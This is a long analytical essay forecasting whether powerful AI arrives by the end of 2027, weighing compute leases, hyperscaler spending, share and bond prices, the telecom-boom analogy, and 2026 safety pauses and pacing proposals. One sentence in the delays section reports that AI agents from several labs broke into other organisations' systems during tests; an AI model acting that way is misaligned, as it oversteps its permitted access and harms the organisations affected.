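In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, one of Musk's main competitors. Musk's latest date for superintelligence at the time was the end of that year. The first contract was worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and later agreements raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

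Patel's argument applies to Musk at least as well as to Amodei. If Musk believed that superintelligence was months away and that more compute would bring it sooner, he should have wanted to keep the machines. By renting them out, he helped a rival get there first. The full rent is about $37 billion a year, while SpaceX's AI division earned only $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. At least for now, the machines seem to be worth more to SpaceX rented out than used to train and run its own models.

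But SpaceXAI can also end the leases on 90 days' notice after the initial periods, so Musk might expect a breakthrough and plan to take the machines back when he needs them. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares in June, and a large rental contract would have appealed to investors. The leases are therefore moderate evidence that Musk didn't act on his 2026 date, in addition to his long record of missed dates. If SpaceXAI gave notice in 2027 and moved the machines to its own training, outsiders should take that more seriously than another interview.

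The leases also complicate Amodei's warning about bankruptcy, because a company that buys too much compute can rent it to one that bought too little. SpaceX did this in 2026, when Anthropic was short of machines. But if all the AI companies had ordered compute for powerful AI in 2027 and it came in 2030, they would all have spare machines at once and rents would collapse. Broadcom's equipment might be especially hard to rent out, because the specialised chips it makes for Google suit fewer users than Nvidia's. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers them riskier to re-lease for this reason.

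### OpenAI's larger promises

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so nobody outside the company can divide its commitments into firm and cancellable parts. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is a year old and comes from a social media post, so it is only good enough for a rough comparison.

Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion comes to $175 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by year-end, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI's average yearly commitment would be 2.5 times that year-end figure. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its annualised revenue in October. To earn $1.50 per dollar of compute,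 OpenAI would need average revenue of about $260 billion a year, nearly four times its projected year-end rate.

OpenAI has ordered more compute than Anthropic, but Altman's public statements don't suggest that he expects powerful AI much sooner than Amodei does, so the size of an order doesn't by itself reveal when a company expects powerful AI. OpenAI may have expected faster sales growth or been more willing to risk a shortfall. Amodei told Patel that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending without understanding the risk. That remark deserves little weight because he was talking about rivals and offered no evidence. He also gave a more useful reason for the companies to differ, which is that businesses are steadier customers than consumers.

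OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and will have to publish it before it lists its shares. An outsider can then repeat the test used for Anthropic by comparing the first year's minimum payments with current run-rate revenue, and the later payments with the growth needed to cover them. Amounts that OpenAI can cancel should be counted separately. If the payments it can't cancel for 2028 were several times its revenue, OpenAI's managers would be betting on a large change in what AI can earn, and probably in what it can do.

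### The share that goes to research

How a company divides its compute between research and customers is more revealing than how much it orders. Serving customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use.

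Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, even as it kept about two-thirds of its spending for uses other than serving them. This suggests that its high research share wasn't a result of weak sales. A high share alone wouldn't show that, because when customers want less than a company expected, more capacity is left for research, as Amodei explained to Patel.

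With that choice, Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue for the sake of later models. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had moved $1 billion from research to serving customers and sold the capacity at the same rate, it would have taken in another $6.8 billion. The true loss was probably smaller, though still large, because the waiting customers might have paid less and some machines may suit only one kind of work.

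Its managers must therefore expect those models to be valuable, though competition would push them toward the same choice. Patel pointed out that a developer that stopped training new models might stay profitable for only about two months before its rivals overtook it, so even an executive who expected powerful AI in 2040 would have to pay for next year's model. The 66 percent share is informative only in how far it exceeds the 50 percent in Amodei's example, since he had argued that returns diminish as the share rises. Even this excess is uncertain, because he said that 50 percent was not Anthropic's exact target and the 66 percent includes employees' everyday use of Claude.

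A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1.5 seems fair for the research share as evidence of powerful AI by the end of 2027. The share reflects the judgement of people who have seen unreleased models and gave up sales to act on that judgement, but they could have made the same choice to achieve ordinary progress.

The share will be easier to interpret in 2027, when capacity from SpaceXAI, Broadcom and AMD reduces the shortage. If it rises while sales fall short of Anthropic's plans, the company has probably bought too much compute and is using the surplus for research. If it rises while customers are still waiting, managers are giving up revenue they could have earned that year, and the outsider should raise the likelihood ratio.

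## Read hyperscaler spending and market prices

Anthropic's suppliers have to pay for data centers before Anthropic can rent them, and they report their spending every quarter. Share and bond prices change every trading day. An outsider can follow both spending and prices through 2027, but both also change for reasons that have little to do with when a capability will arrive.

### What companies have spent and what they plan to spend

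News reports on capex often fail to distinguish three figures: what a company has already spent, what its managers expect to spend over a year (guidance), and what outside analysts forecast on average (the consensus estimate).

| Company | Spent in one quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Rise in consensus estimate for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion (July–September) | $195–205 billion | 266%, to $301 billion |
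| Amazon | $44.2 billion (January–March) | About $220 billion | 147% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion (July–September) | About $190 billion | 78% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion (July–September) | $135–145 billion | 162% |
| Oracle | – | – | 262% |

Alphabet's spending and guidance come from TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026), and Meta's come from its third-quarter results (2026). Amazon's quarterly figure and Microsoft's guidance come from Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), and Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from the Israeli news site ynet. Amazon's guidance comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That article gives Microsoft's guidance as $175 billion, so the $190 billion in the table, which dates from April, may be out of date. The last column comes from a Barron's analysis that Mint republished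 (2026).

Oracle's financial year runs from June to May, so it gives no guidance for calendar 2026. Its fiscal 2027 began in June 2026 and Microsoft's began in July. A sum of the five companies' "2027" estimates therefore combines different twelve-month periods, two of which were about half over by December.

In October, Alphabet and Meta indicated that they would spend more in 2027, but neither gave a figure. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected capex to "increase significantly" and deferred details until the fourth-quarter report, according to Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that finding more users for its AI system Muse would "require significant investment." Meta gives no guidance beyond the current year, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases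 Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). Oracle's forecast of at least $90 billion for its fiscal 2027 is for revenue, not capital spending.

"Significantly" could mean 20 percent or 60 percent. The outsider can narrow it down by multiplying Alphabet's spending in the latest quarter by four, which gives about $206 billion. At that pace, Alphabet would spend slightly more in 2027 than the top of its range for 2026. To reach the analysts' $301 billion, it would have to spend 46 percent more than $206 billion.

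Readers can also use a company's guidance to work out what it expects to spend in the quarter it hasn't reported yet. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its full-year guidance leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter, 41 to 70 percent more than in the third. Even at the low end, Meta would enter 2027 spending at a rate of almost $200 billion a year.

Headlines about raised spending guidance can mislead, because a company may have raised only the bottom of its range. Meta's guidance was $125–145 billion in April, $130–145 billion in its second-quarter results (2026) and $135–145 billion in October. The top stayed the same, so the managers had become more certain of their plan without enlarging it.

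Microsoft's $45.2 billion was 11 percent below the $50.7 billion analysts expected, but one low figure is poor evidence that a company wants fewer machines, because a late delivery moves spending into the next quarter. Capex also leaves out capacity that a company rents. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Ashkenazi expected Alphabet's use of other companies' clouds to hurt its profit margins. Alphabet therefore had more computing capacity than its capex implied.

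### How analysts fell behind

Barron's found no precedent for the recent revisions in more than a decade of forecasts. Analysts had raised their initial fiscal 2027 spending estimates for the five companies by an average of 183 percent, compared with an average revision of 33 percent over the past decade. Their initial estimate for Alphabet was $82 billion.

Analysts mostly raised their estimates to catch up with what the companies were spending and announcing. An outsider who treats both higher company guidance and higher analyst estimates as evidence is therefore counting much of the same information twice.

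Forecasts of 2027 spending also differ by source. The research service Visible Alpha put spending on tech infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies gave a consensus of $1.04 trillion in 2027 for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expected spending to grow 58 percent to about $1.4 trillion in 2027 (finanzen.net, *Tech-Übergewichtung sinkt*, 2026). That implies about $890 billion for 2026, so Goldman either counts more companies than Visible Alpha or expects more spending that year.

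The growth rate is easier to compare than the total. Visible Alpha's figures imply that hyperscaler spending will grow 96 percent in 2026 and 52 percent in 2027. Spending would still set a record in 2027, but its growth rate would fall by almost half.

### From dollars to working machines

More spending can mean more chips or the same chips at a higher price. In April, Meta added $10 billion to its 2026 spending guidance, raising the midpoint by 8 percent, from $125 billion to $135 billion. Rising component prices drove the increase "in part," according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 listed component prices first among the main causes, ahead of data center construction. If higher component prices accounted for, say, $7 billion of the increase, only the remaining $3 billion would buy anything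 extra, or about 2 percent more than the original guidance.

Memory makers' profits suggest the same. Techzine reported in the spring that Samsung's margin had reached a record 72 percent during a shortage of memory chips. Samsung was charging far more for the chips than they cost to make, so part of the rise in hyperscaler capex went to suppliers' profits.

To correct for prices, the outsider divides the growth in spending by the growth in cost:

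growth in capacity = (1 + growth in spending) / (1 + growth in price) − 1

If hyperscalers' spending rises by 52 percent in 2027 and a data center of the same size costs 25 percent more, they will add about 22 percent more capacity in 2027 than they added in 2026 (1.52/1.25 ≈ 1.22).

Dividing 2026's $790 billion in capex by the 10 to 15 gigawatts that Amodei thought the industry was adding gives a cost of $53 billion to $79 billion per gigawatt. This is a rough estimate, because some of the money pays for sites that open later and Amazon's capex includes warehouses. The $1.2 trillion expected for 2027 would buy 20 gigawatts at $60 billion each, or 16 at $75 billion. New chips also do more calculations with the same electricity. If the chips installed in 2027 do 1.5 times as many calculations per gigawatt as those installed in 2026, 16 gigawatts of them will do as much as 24 gigawatts of the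 older ones.

The delay between paying for equipment and using it depends on what a company buys. It pays for a building during construction, but for most chips around the time they arrive. Capex in 2027 will therefore include spending on chips that go into use within months and on buildings that open a year or two later.

Suppose a company installs chips in a finished building in March 2027. Its engineers spend two months getting them working together, then four months training a model on them. The model is finished in September, which leaves time for testing before the end of the year. If the chips arrive in August, the model is finished in February 2028. On this schedule, chips that arrive after June can't train a new model by December 31, but they can free other machines for training by running experiments or serving customers.

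If construction takes one to two years, a data center that a company orders in January 2027 will open between January 2028 and January 2029, and the first models trained there will be finished in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Most of the spending that executives announce during 2027 will therefore affect models finished after that year, and a spending cut in February 2027 would weaken a forecast for 2029 much more than one for December 2027.

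### The doubts of November 2026

Investors lost confidence in the spending soon after analysts caught up with it. From November 6 to 12, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers with $461 billion under management. Of these, 52 percent expected an AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months (CNA, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026), up from 30 percent in October (聯合新聞網, *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅*, 2026). Managers who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. The managers also made their largest monthly cut to technology shareholdings since June 2006.

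The 52 percent is the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one. They were predicting that at least one company would cut, so a manager could expect a cut and still think that any particular company would probably go ahead with its plans. For example, if each of five hyperscalers independently had a 14 percent chance of cutting, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53 percent. Total spending could also rise as much as Goldman expects even if one company cuts.

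Fund managers had complained before. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports that a November 2025 Bank of America note on the same survey was titled "Slow down, hyperscalers." The hyperscalers then roughly doubled their spending. A year later, the share of managers who wanted companies to spend more had fallen from 29 to 16 percent, but investors' preferences have been a poor guide to what companies do.

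Companies may find the bond market harder to ignore. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government, and a credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance against a borrower's default. Jefferies reported on November 5 that bond spreads had clearly widened and CDS prices had clearly risen. Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the capex race might peak in 2026 or at least pause.

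Lenders matter more than they did a year ago because some hyperscalers now spend more than their businesses bring in. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it generated, and raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. Meta was $2.1 billion short, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, which also relayed a Bank of America estimate that the group could be $163 billion short in 2027. Oracle has the least room to borrow more. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reported that S&P Global rated it one notch above junk in June. If lenders ask for much higher interest, Oracle may have to delay construction even if its managers remain as optimistic as before.

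Spreads reflect how much lenders fear not being repaid. Dividing the spread by the share of the loan that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. For example, a spread of 1.2 percentage points and a loss of 60 percent in a default imply a 2 percent chance. The true chance is usually lower, because part of the spread compensates lenders for taking the risk. Lenders earn the same interest whether AI transforms the economy or only sells well, so a wider spread may mean that they expect slower progress in AI, or only that the company has borrowed too much.

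Analysts hadn't cut their 2027 estimates by the middle of November. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, wrote that analysts were trimming forecasts, but the example was one investor on CNBC who had expected $7 trillion of data center spending by 2030 and now thought it might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion. That forecast covers the whole period to 2030, not 2027 alone.

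Companies that rent out computing capacity reported strong demand. CoreWeave, one of the largest, told investors that it was "largely sold out through 2027" and that prices for its older chips had risen by 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time, and it charged 20 percent more when contracts came up for renewal. Older chips would normally get cheaper first if buyers were losing interest, so outsiders can watch those rental prices, as well as the surveys, for early warning of a surplus.

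### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on November 19 at $111.50. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised to employees, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The next day they fell to $83 before closing at about $89, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026).

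The price fell 28 percent between the first day's high of $115 and the second day's low. Investors could not plausibly have learned enough about AI in a day to justify the drop. The whole market was falling, and the Nasdaq was finishing its worst week in more than six years. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as head of Nvidia, which unsettled investors in AI companies.

Even a stable price wouldn't reveal a date. In a simplified model with two outcomes, the company's value today is

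V = pH + (1 − p)L

where H is its value if powerful AI arrives by the end of 2027, L is its value if it doesn't, and p is the probability that investors give to an arrival. The outsider can observe V but has to guess H and L:

| Value if powerful AI arrives (H) | Value if it doesn't (L) | Implied probability at $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $8 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 4% |
| $8 trillion | $1 trillion | 11% |
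| $4 trillion | $1 trillion | 25% |

All three rows fit the same share price. H is especially uncertain because competitors might also have powerful AI, and a government might take control of it or limit what Anthropic can charge. So even someone certain that powerful AI would arrive in 2027 could refuse to buy the shares.

Changes in the price are a little more useful, provided the outsider first subtracts the average change for similar companies. If Anthropic rises by 12 percent on the day an independent evaluator publishes a strong result, while other AI shares rise by 2 percent, the remaining 10 percent probably reflects the result. The outsider still couldn't tell whether investors now expected powerful AI sooner or only expected Anthropic to sell more of its current products.

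Some of the trading in 2027 will have nothing to do with AI progress. Funds that track a stock index have to buy shares when the index adds a company. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Employees and early investors can't sell most of their shares yet. That restriction ends in stages around the first earnings reports, and partly for this reason, the data company PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares. A price drop on the day a large block of shares can first be sold is therefore no reason to change a capability forecast.

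Broad market prices are also an unreliable measure of AI's abilities. The Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4 percent on November 5, according to The Paypers, as investors worried that companies would build fewer data centers after the US midterm elections. On the same day, METR published the best public evidence of an acceleration, reporting that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. An outsider relying on share prices would have concluded that progress was slowing.

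Investors can also react differently to the same kind of announcement a few months apart. Alphabet raised its capex guidance in both April and July. Its shares rose 6.6 percent in late trading after the April announcement, when the company also reported strong cloud sales, and fell about 7 percent after the July one.

### Anthropic's debt

On the first day of trading, Amodei told CNBC that "at some point in the future we're hoping to be investment grade." A borrower is investment grade if ratings agencies consider it fairly unlikely to default. His answer implies that Anthropic wasn't yet investment grade, which is consistent with the 9 percent interest on its planned notes to Broadcom.

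A company can be a risky borrower even if it is about to build powerful AI. Suppose lenders see a 25 percent chance that Anthropic becomes the most valuable company in history, a 65 percent chance that it does well enough to pay its debts, and a 10 percent chance that it fails. Lenders get back only what they lent plus interest, however well the company does, so they set the interest rate by the chance of failure, while shareholders would care far more about the 25 percent chance.

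If Anthropic later sells ordinary bonds, an outsider can compare the interest rates on those due in 2028 and those due in 2033. A much higher rate on the later bonds would be evidence about the revenue date, because it would suggest that lenders trust Anthropic's present sales but worry that its growth won't cover the large contracts.

### What interest rates might reveal

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) as a price that would respond to powerful AI no matter which company built it. They argued that if people expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have little reason to go without things now in order to have slightly more later. If they expected AI to kill everyone, they would have no reason to save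 at all. In both cases people would save less and borrow more, so real interest rates would rise years before transformative AI arrived.

A standard equation expresses the argument:

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. If people expected 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

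The paper supported the equation with data from several countries, in which higher long-run growth forecasts went with higher real rates. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent when the argument was first published in early 2023. The paper concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI within the next few decades, whether it turned out well or badly.

For a forecast about 2027, it matters how small a probability the bond market could reveal. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for three years and then jumps to 30 percent for seven. In the same model, without the extinction term, the yield on a ten-year bond depends on how likely investors think the jump is:

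| Probability of the jump | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 8.6% |

The yield rises slowly because a bond's payment is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes, so the price depends mostly on that case. A yield of 3 percent would be strong evidence that investors don't see a 50 percent chance of a boom. But a 10 percent chance adds less than a percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by that much. Bond yields could therefore show that investors don't think an AI boom is likely, but not whether they give it a 10 percent chance or none.

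There are also reasons to doubt the equation. A worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, and if enough people do the same, interest rates fall. If most of the new wealth goes to a few owners, average growth is a poor guide to how the typical saver will live. Someone who thinks the market is wrong may decline to bet against it. She could lose money for years while waiting for others to agree, and if AI then makes everyone rich, her winnings will matter less to her. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered that she would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, which could happen well before the AI arrived.

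The investment boom can itself push up real interest rates, because hyperscalers that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with other borrowers. This can happen even if their lenders expect nothing unusual from AI, so a rise in real rates in 2027 would be weaker evidence for transformative AI than it would have been in 2023.

In a later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what one would expect if each new model had convinced investors that a boom was coming. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. But investors react only to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive release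 if investors had expected an even better model. There were also few releases, and other economic news affected yields in the same weeks.

Amodei expected powerful AI, as he defines it, to take years to diffuse, so it wouldn't have to bring 30 percent growth at once. Low real rates are a reason to doubt a sudden economic transformation in 2028, but only slight evidence against a laboratory having a system that meets his definition in December 2027.

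### The telecom boom

Investors have acted on a claim of exponential growth in computing before. In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNet ran a large part of the internet's main network, said repeatedly that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and other companies, journalists and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratories, checked the claim against what they could learn about actual traffic. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. For a short time in 1995 and 1996, it had grown about as fast as the executives claimed, and people kept repeating the claim after growth returned to its earlier rate.

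Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 12.6 in a year and by about 25,000 in four years. Doubling once a year multiplies it by 16 in four years. A company that planned its network for the first rate when traffic grew at the second would have built about 1,500 times the capacity it needed after four years.

No company built quite that much, but telecom companies raised huge sums and laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use. Prices for network capacity collapsed, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, though traffic kept growing throughout. Investors were right that the internet would become enormous, but many lost their money because they overestimated how fast it would grow.

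During the boom, the spending seemed to confirm the claim. Executives said traffic was growing explosively, so network companies ordered equipment. Equipment makers then reported record sales, and investors took those sales as proof of the traffic growth. This made it easier for network companies to raise money for the next order, and some equipment makers even lent it to them. Companies could cite each other's spending as evidence, but few people had measured the traffic.

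Today's AI companies depend on each other in a similar way. Anthropic is one of Google's largest cloud customers, and TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has committed to using up to a million of Google's AI chips. Part of Alphabet's capital spending and part of Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers therefore reflect Anthropic's own forecast of demand.

AI investors do have better evidence of demand than telecom investors had. Companies left much of the new fiber unused, whereas today's AI chips are in use almost all the time. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the Barron's article that the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI already shows that people will pay for AI. But heavy chip use doesn't prove that customer demand is equally high, because developers use much of their compute for research and pay for some of it with investors' money. If investors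 stopped funding research, some of those chips could become idle even if customer demand stayed the same.

Strong demand also wouldn't make an executive's date correct. Customers can pay hundreds of billions of dollars for AI that helps with programming and paperwork even if no system meets all the criteria for powerful AI. Coffman and Odlyzko settled their question by measuring the quantity people were making claims about. The closest equivalents for AI deserve more weight than any capex announcement. They are METR's assessment of Anthropic, which supported the claim of faster progress, and OpenAI's data on real research tasks, which Naam used to argue against it.

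A rise in hyperscaler spending should count as only weak evidence that powerful AI will exist by the end of 2027, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. Suppose the companies would raise their spending in 2027 with probability 0.95 if powerful AI were going to arrive that year and 0.9 if it weren't. The ratio would be 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, but some of that spending reflects Anthropic's contracts, which have already been counted. If Alphabet raises its spending guidance in early 2027, the outsider should count only the part of the increase that doesn't come from orders AI developers have already announced.

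## Check what could delay a model that is technically on track

Even if new machines arrive on time and the measured trends continue, a company can postpone training a model or withhold a finished one from customers. Shortages of power, chips or money can also delay a model. An outsider who hears of a delay should find out whether it slows research and training, and so postpones the capability itself, or only postpones customers' access to it.

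A model that a company finishes in 2027 but withholds until 2028 still counts as on schedule, though the judges can't test it themselves. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access." Those staff might be able to confirm that such a model exists.

A research delay makes a forecast fail only if the capability would otherwise have arrived shortly before the deadline. If it was equally likely to arrive in any week of 2027, a six-week delay would push it out of the year about 12 percent of the time (6/52), and a three-month delay 25 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because models improve during the year, which makes a late arrival more likely than an early one. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a three-month delay would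 cut the projected horizon at the end of 2027 from 600 hours to about 360.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models that year, though not always because of an incident.

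| Company | What it held back | Time lost | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos, February to June | About four months | Release |
| OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning, in August | Two weeks | Research |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from late September | Under three months by early December | Research |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 28 | At most 59 days until a successor came out | Release |
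| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Research |
| Anthropic | General release of some finished models | No end date given | Release |
| Anthropic | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | No length given | Research |

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited less than two months for its successor, which Zvi (thezvi) listed as released in his November 26 update. An outsider tracking the product's name would have recorded a cancellation, even though there was only a short delay in what OpenAI's best public model could do.

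On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining for its latest model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Johnson mistakenly reported this as a six-week delay to the model's public release. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large dataset. Anthropic therefore plans to start making the model in January 2027, and customers will get it months later.

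Amodei said in 2024 that pretraining alone can take months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Further training and safety tests follow. The forum discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimates that OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4 after pretraining ended, and that Anthropic kept one of its Sonnet models internal for somewhere between two and nine months. Suppose Anthropic starts pretraining in mid-January 2027 and finishes three months later. If it then needs seven months, as estimated for GPT-4, it will release the model in mid-November, and a further three-month delay would push the release into February 2028. If it needs only four months after pretraining, a three-month delay would still allow a release in November 2027.

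In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This pause delays only the public release of finished models. His decision to limit Anthropic staff's use of one model could also slow research, because METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

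The staff changes could also slow research, because people can't improve the next model's abilities while they are fixing its security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Smaller research projects are continuing, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time.

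Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the six weeks cost Anthropic much. It points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is right that the delay did little to Anthropic's 2026 sales, since a model due to start training in November could not have earned anything that year, but the delay will cost Anthropic money in 2027.

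One of the two companies, Anthropic, delayed a release, Mythos, by at least three months for safety reasons. Neither company is known to have lost three months of research. Two companies over one year are a very small sample, and a common correction is to add one imagined case of each outcome. This gives a 50 percent chance, (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), that a given company will delay a release by at least three months in 2027, and a 25 percent chance, (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), that it will lose at least three months of research.

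I think 50 percent is reasonable for releases, because Anthropic entered December with a hold in force that had no end date. For research, 20 percent is closer. Anthropic will extend its six-week pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the delay would have to double to reach three months. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial," because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

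### Pacing proposals, and who could stop a release

Amodei first called for a general slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He wasn't asking companies to stop training, and wrote that "progress will still seem fast." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's response was hostile.

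Support from rivals does not amount to an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei acknowledged some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. For example, competitors that jointly decide how fast to improve their products could face an antitrust case. The leading companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September, but it is a voluntary promise to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so a company that breaks it can still release its model.

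In November Amodei proposed a law that could stop a new model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside tests, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

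Most of these rules would affect research as well as release, a change from rules that apply only when a company sells something. The waiting period would affect only research, and would probably delay it by less than the length of the wait. Suppose AI has raised a company's pace to 1.9 times its old rate, and a new model would raise it to 2.1. If researchers have to keep using the old model for 90 days, they fall behind by 90 × 0.2/2.1, or about nine days. If the new model would have raised the pace to 3 times the old rate, they fall behind by 33 days. Anthropic's trial version lasts only 14 days, which would delay research by little more than one day in the first case.

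The proposed speed limit is far from becoming law. Tech Trenches found that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for it. An earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in October, was much weaker. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A regulator could seldom prove such a risk for an unreleased model.

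OpenAI's ideas are less developed. The day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, but set no threshold or timetable. OpenAI has also suggested pacing development by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a regulator would need to decide which value is too dangerous.

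The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors deciding whether each company stays below it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group concedes that this would take longer to prepare than the alternatives. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a monthly risk of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent, so such a cap is unlikely to delay a model in 2027.

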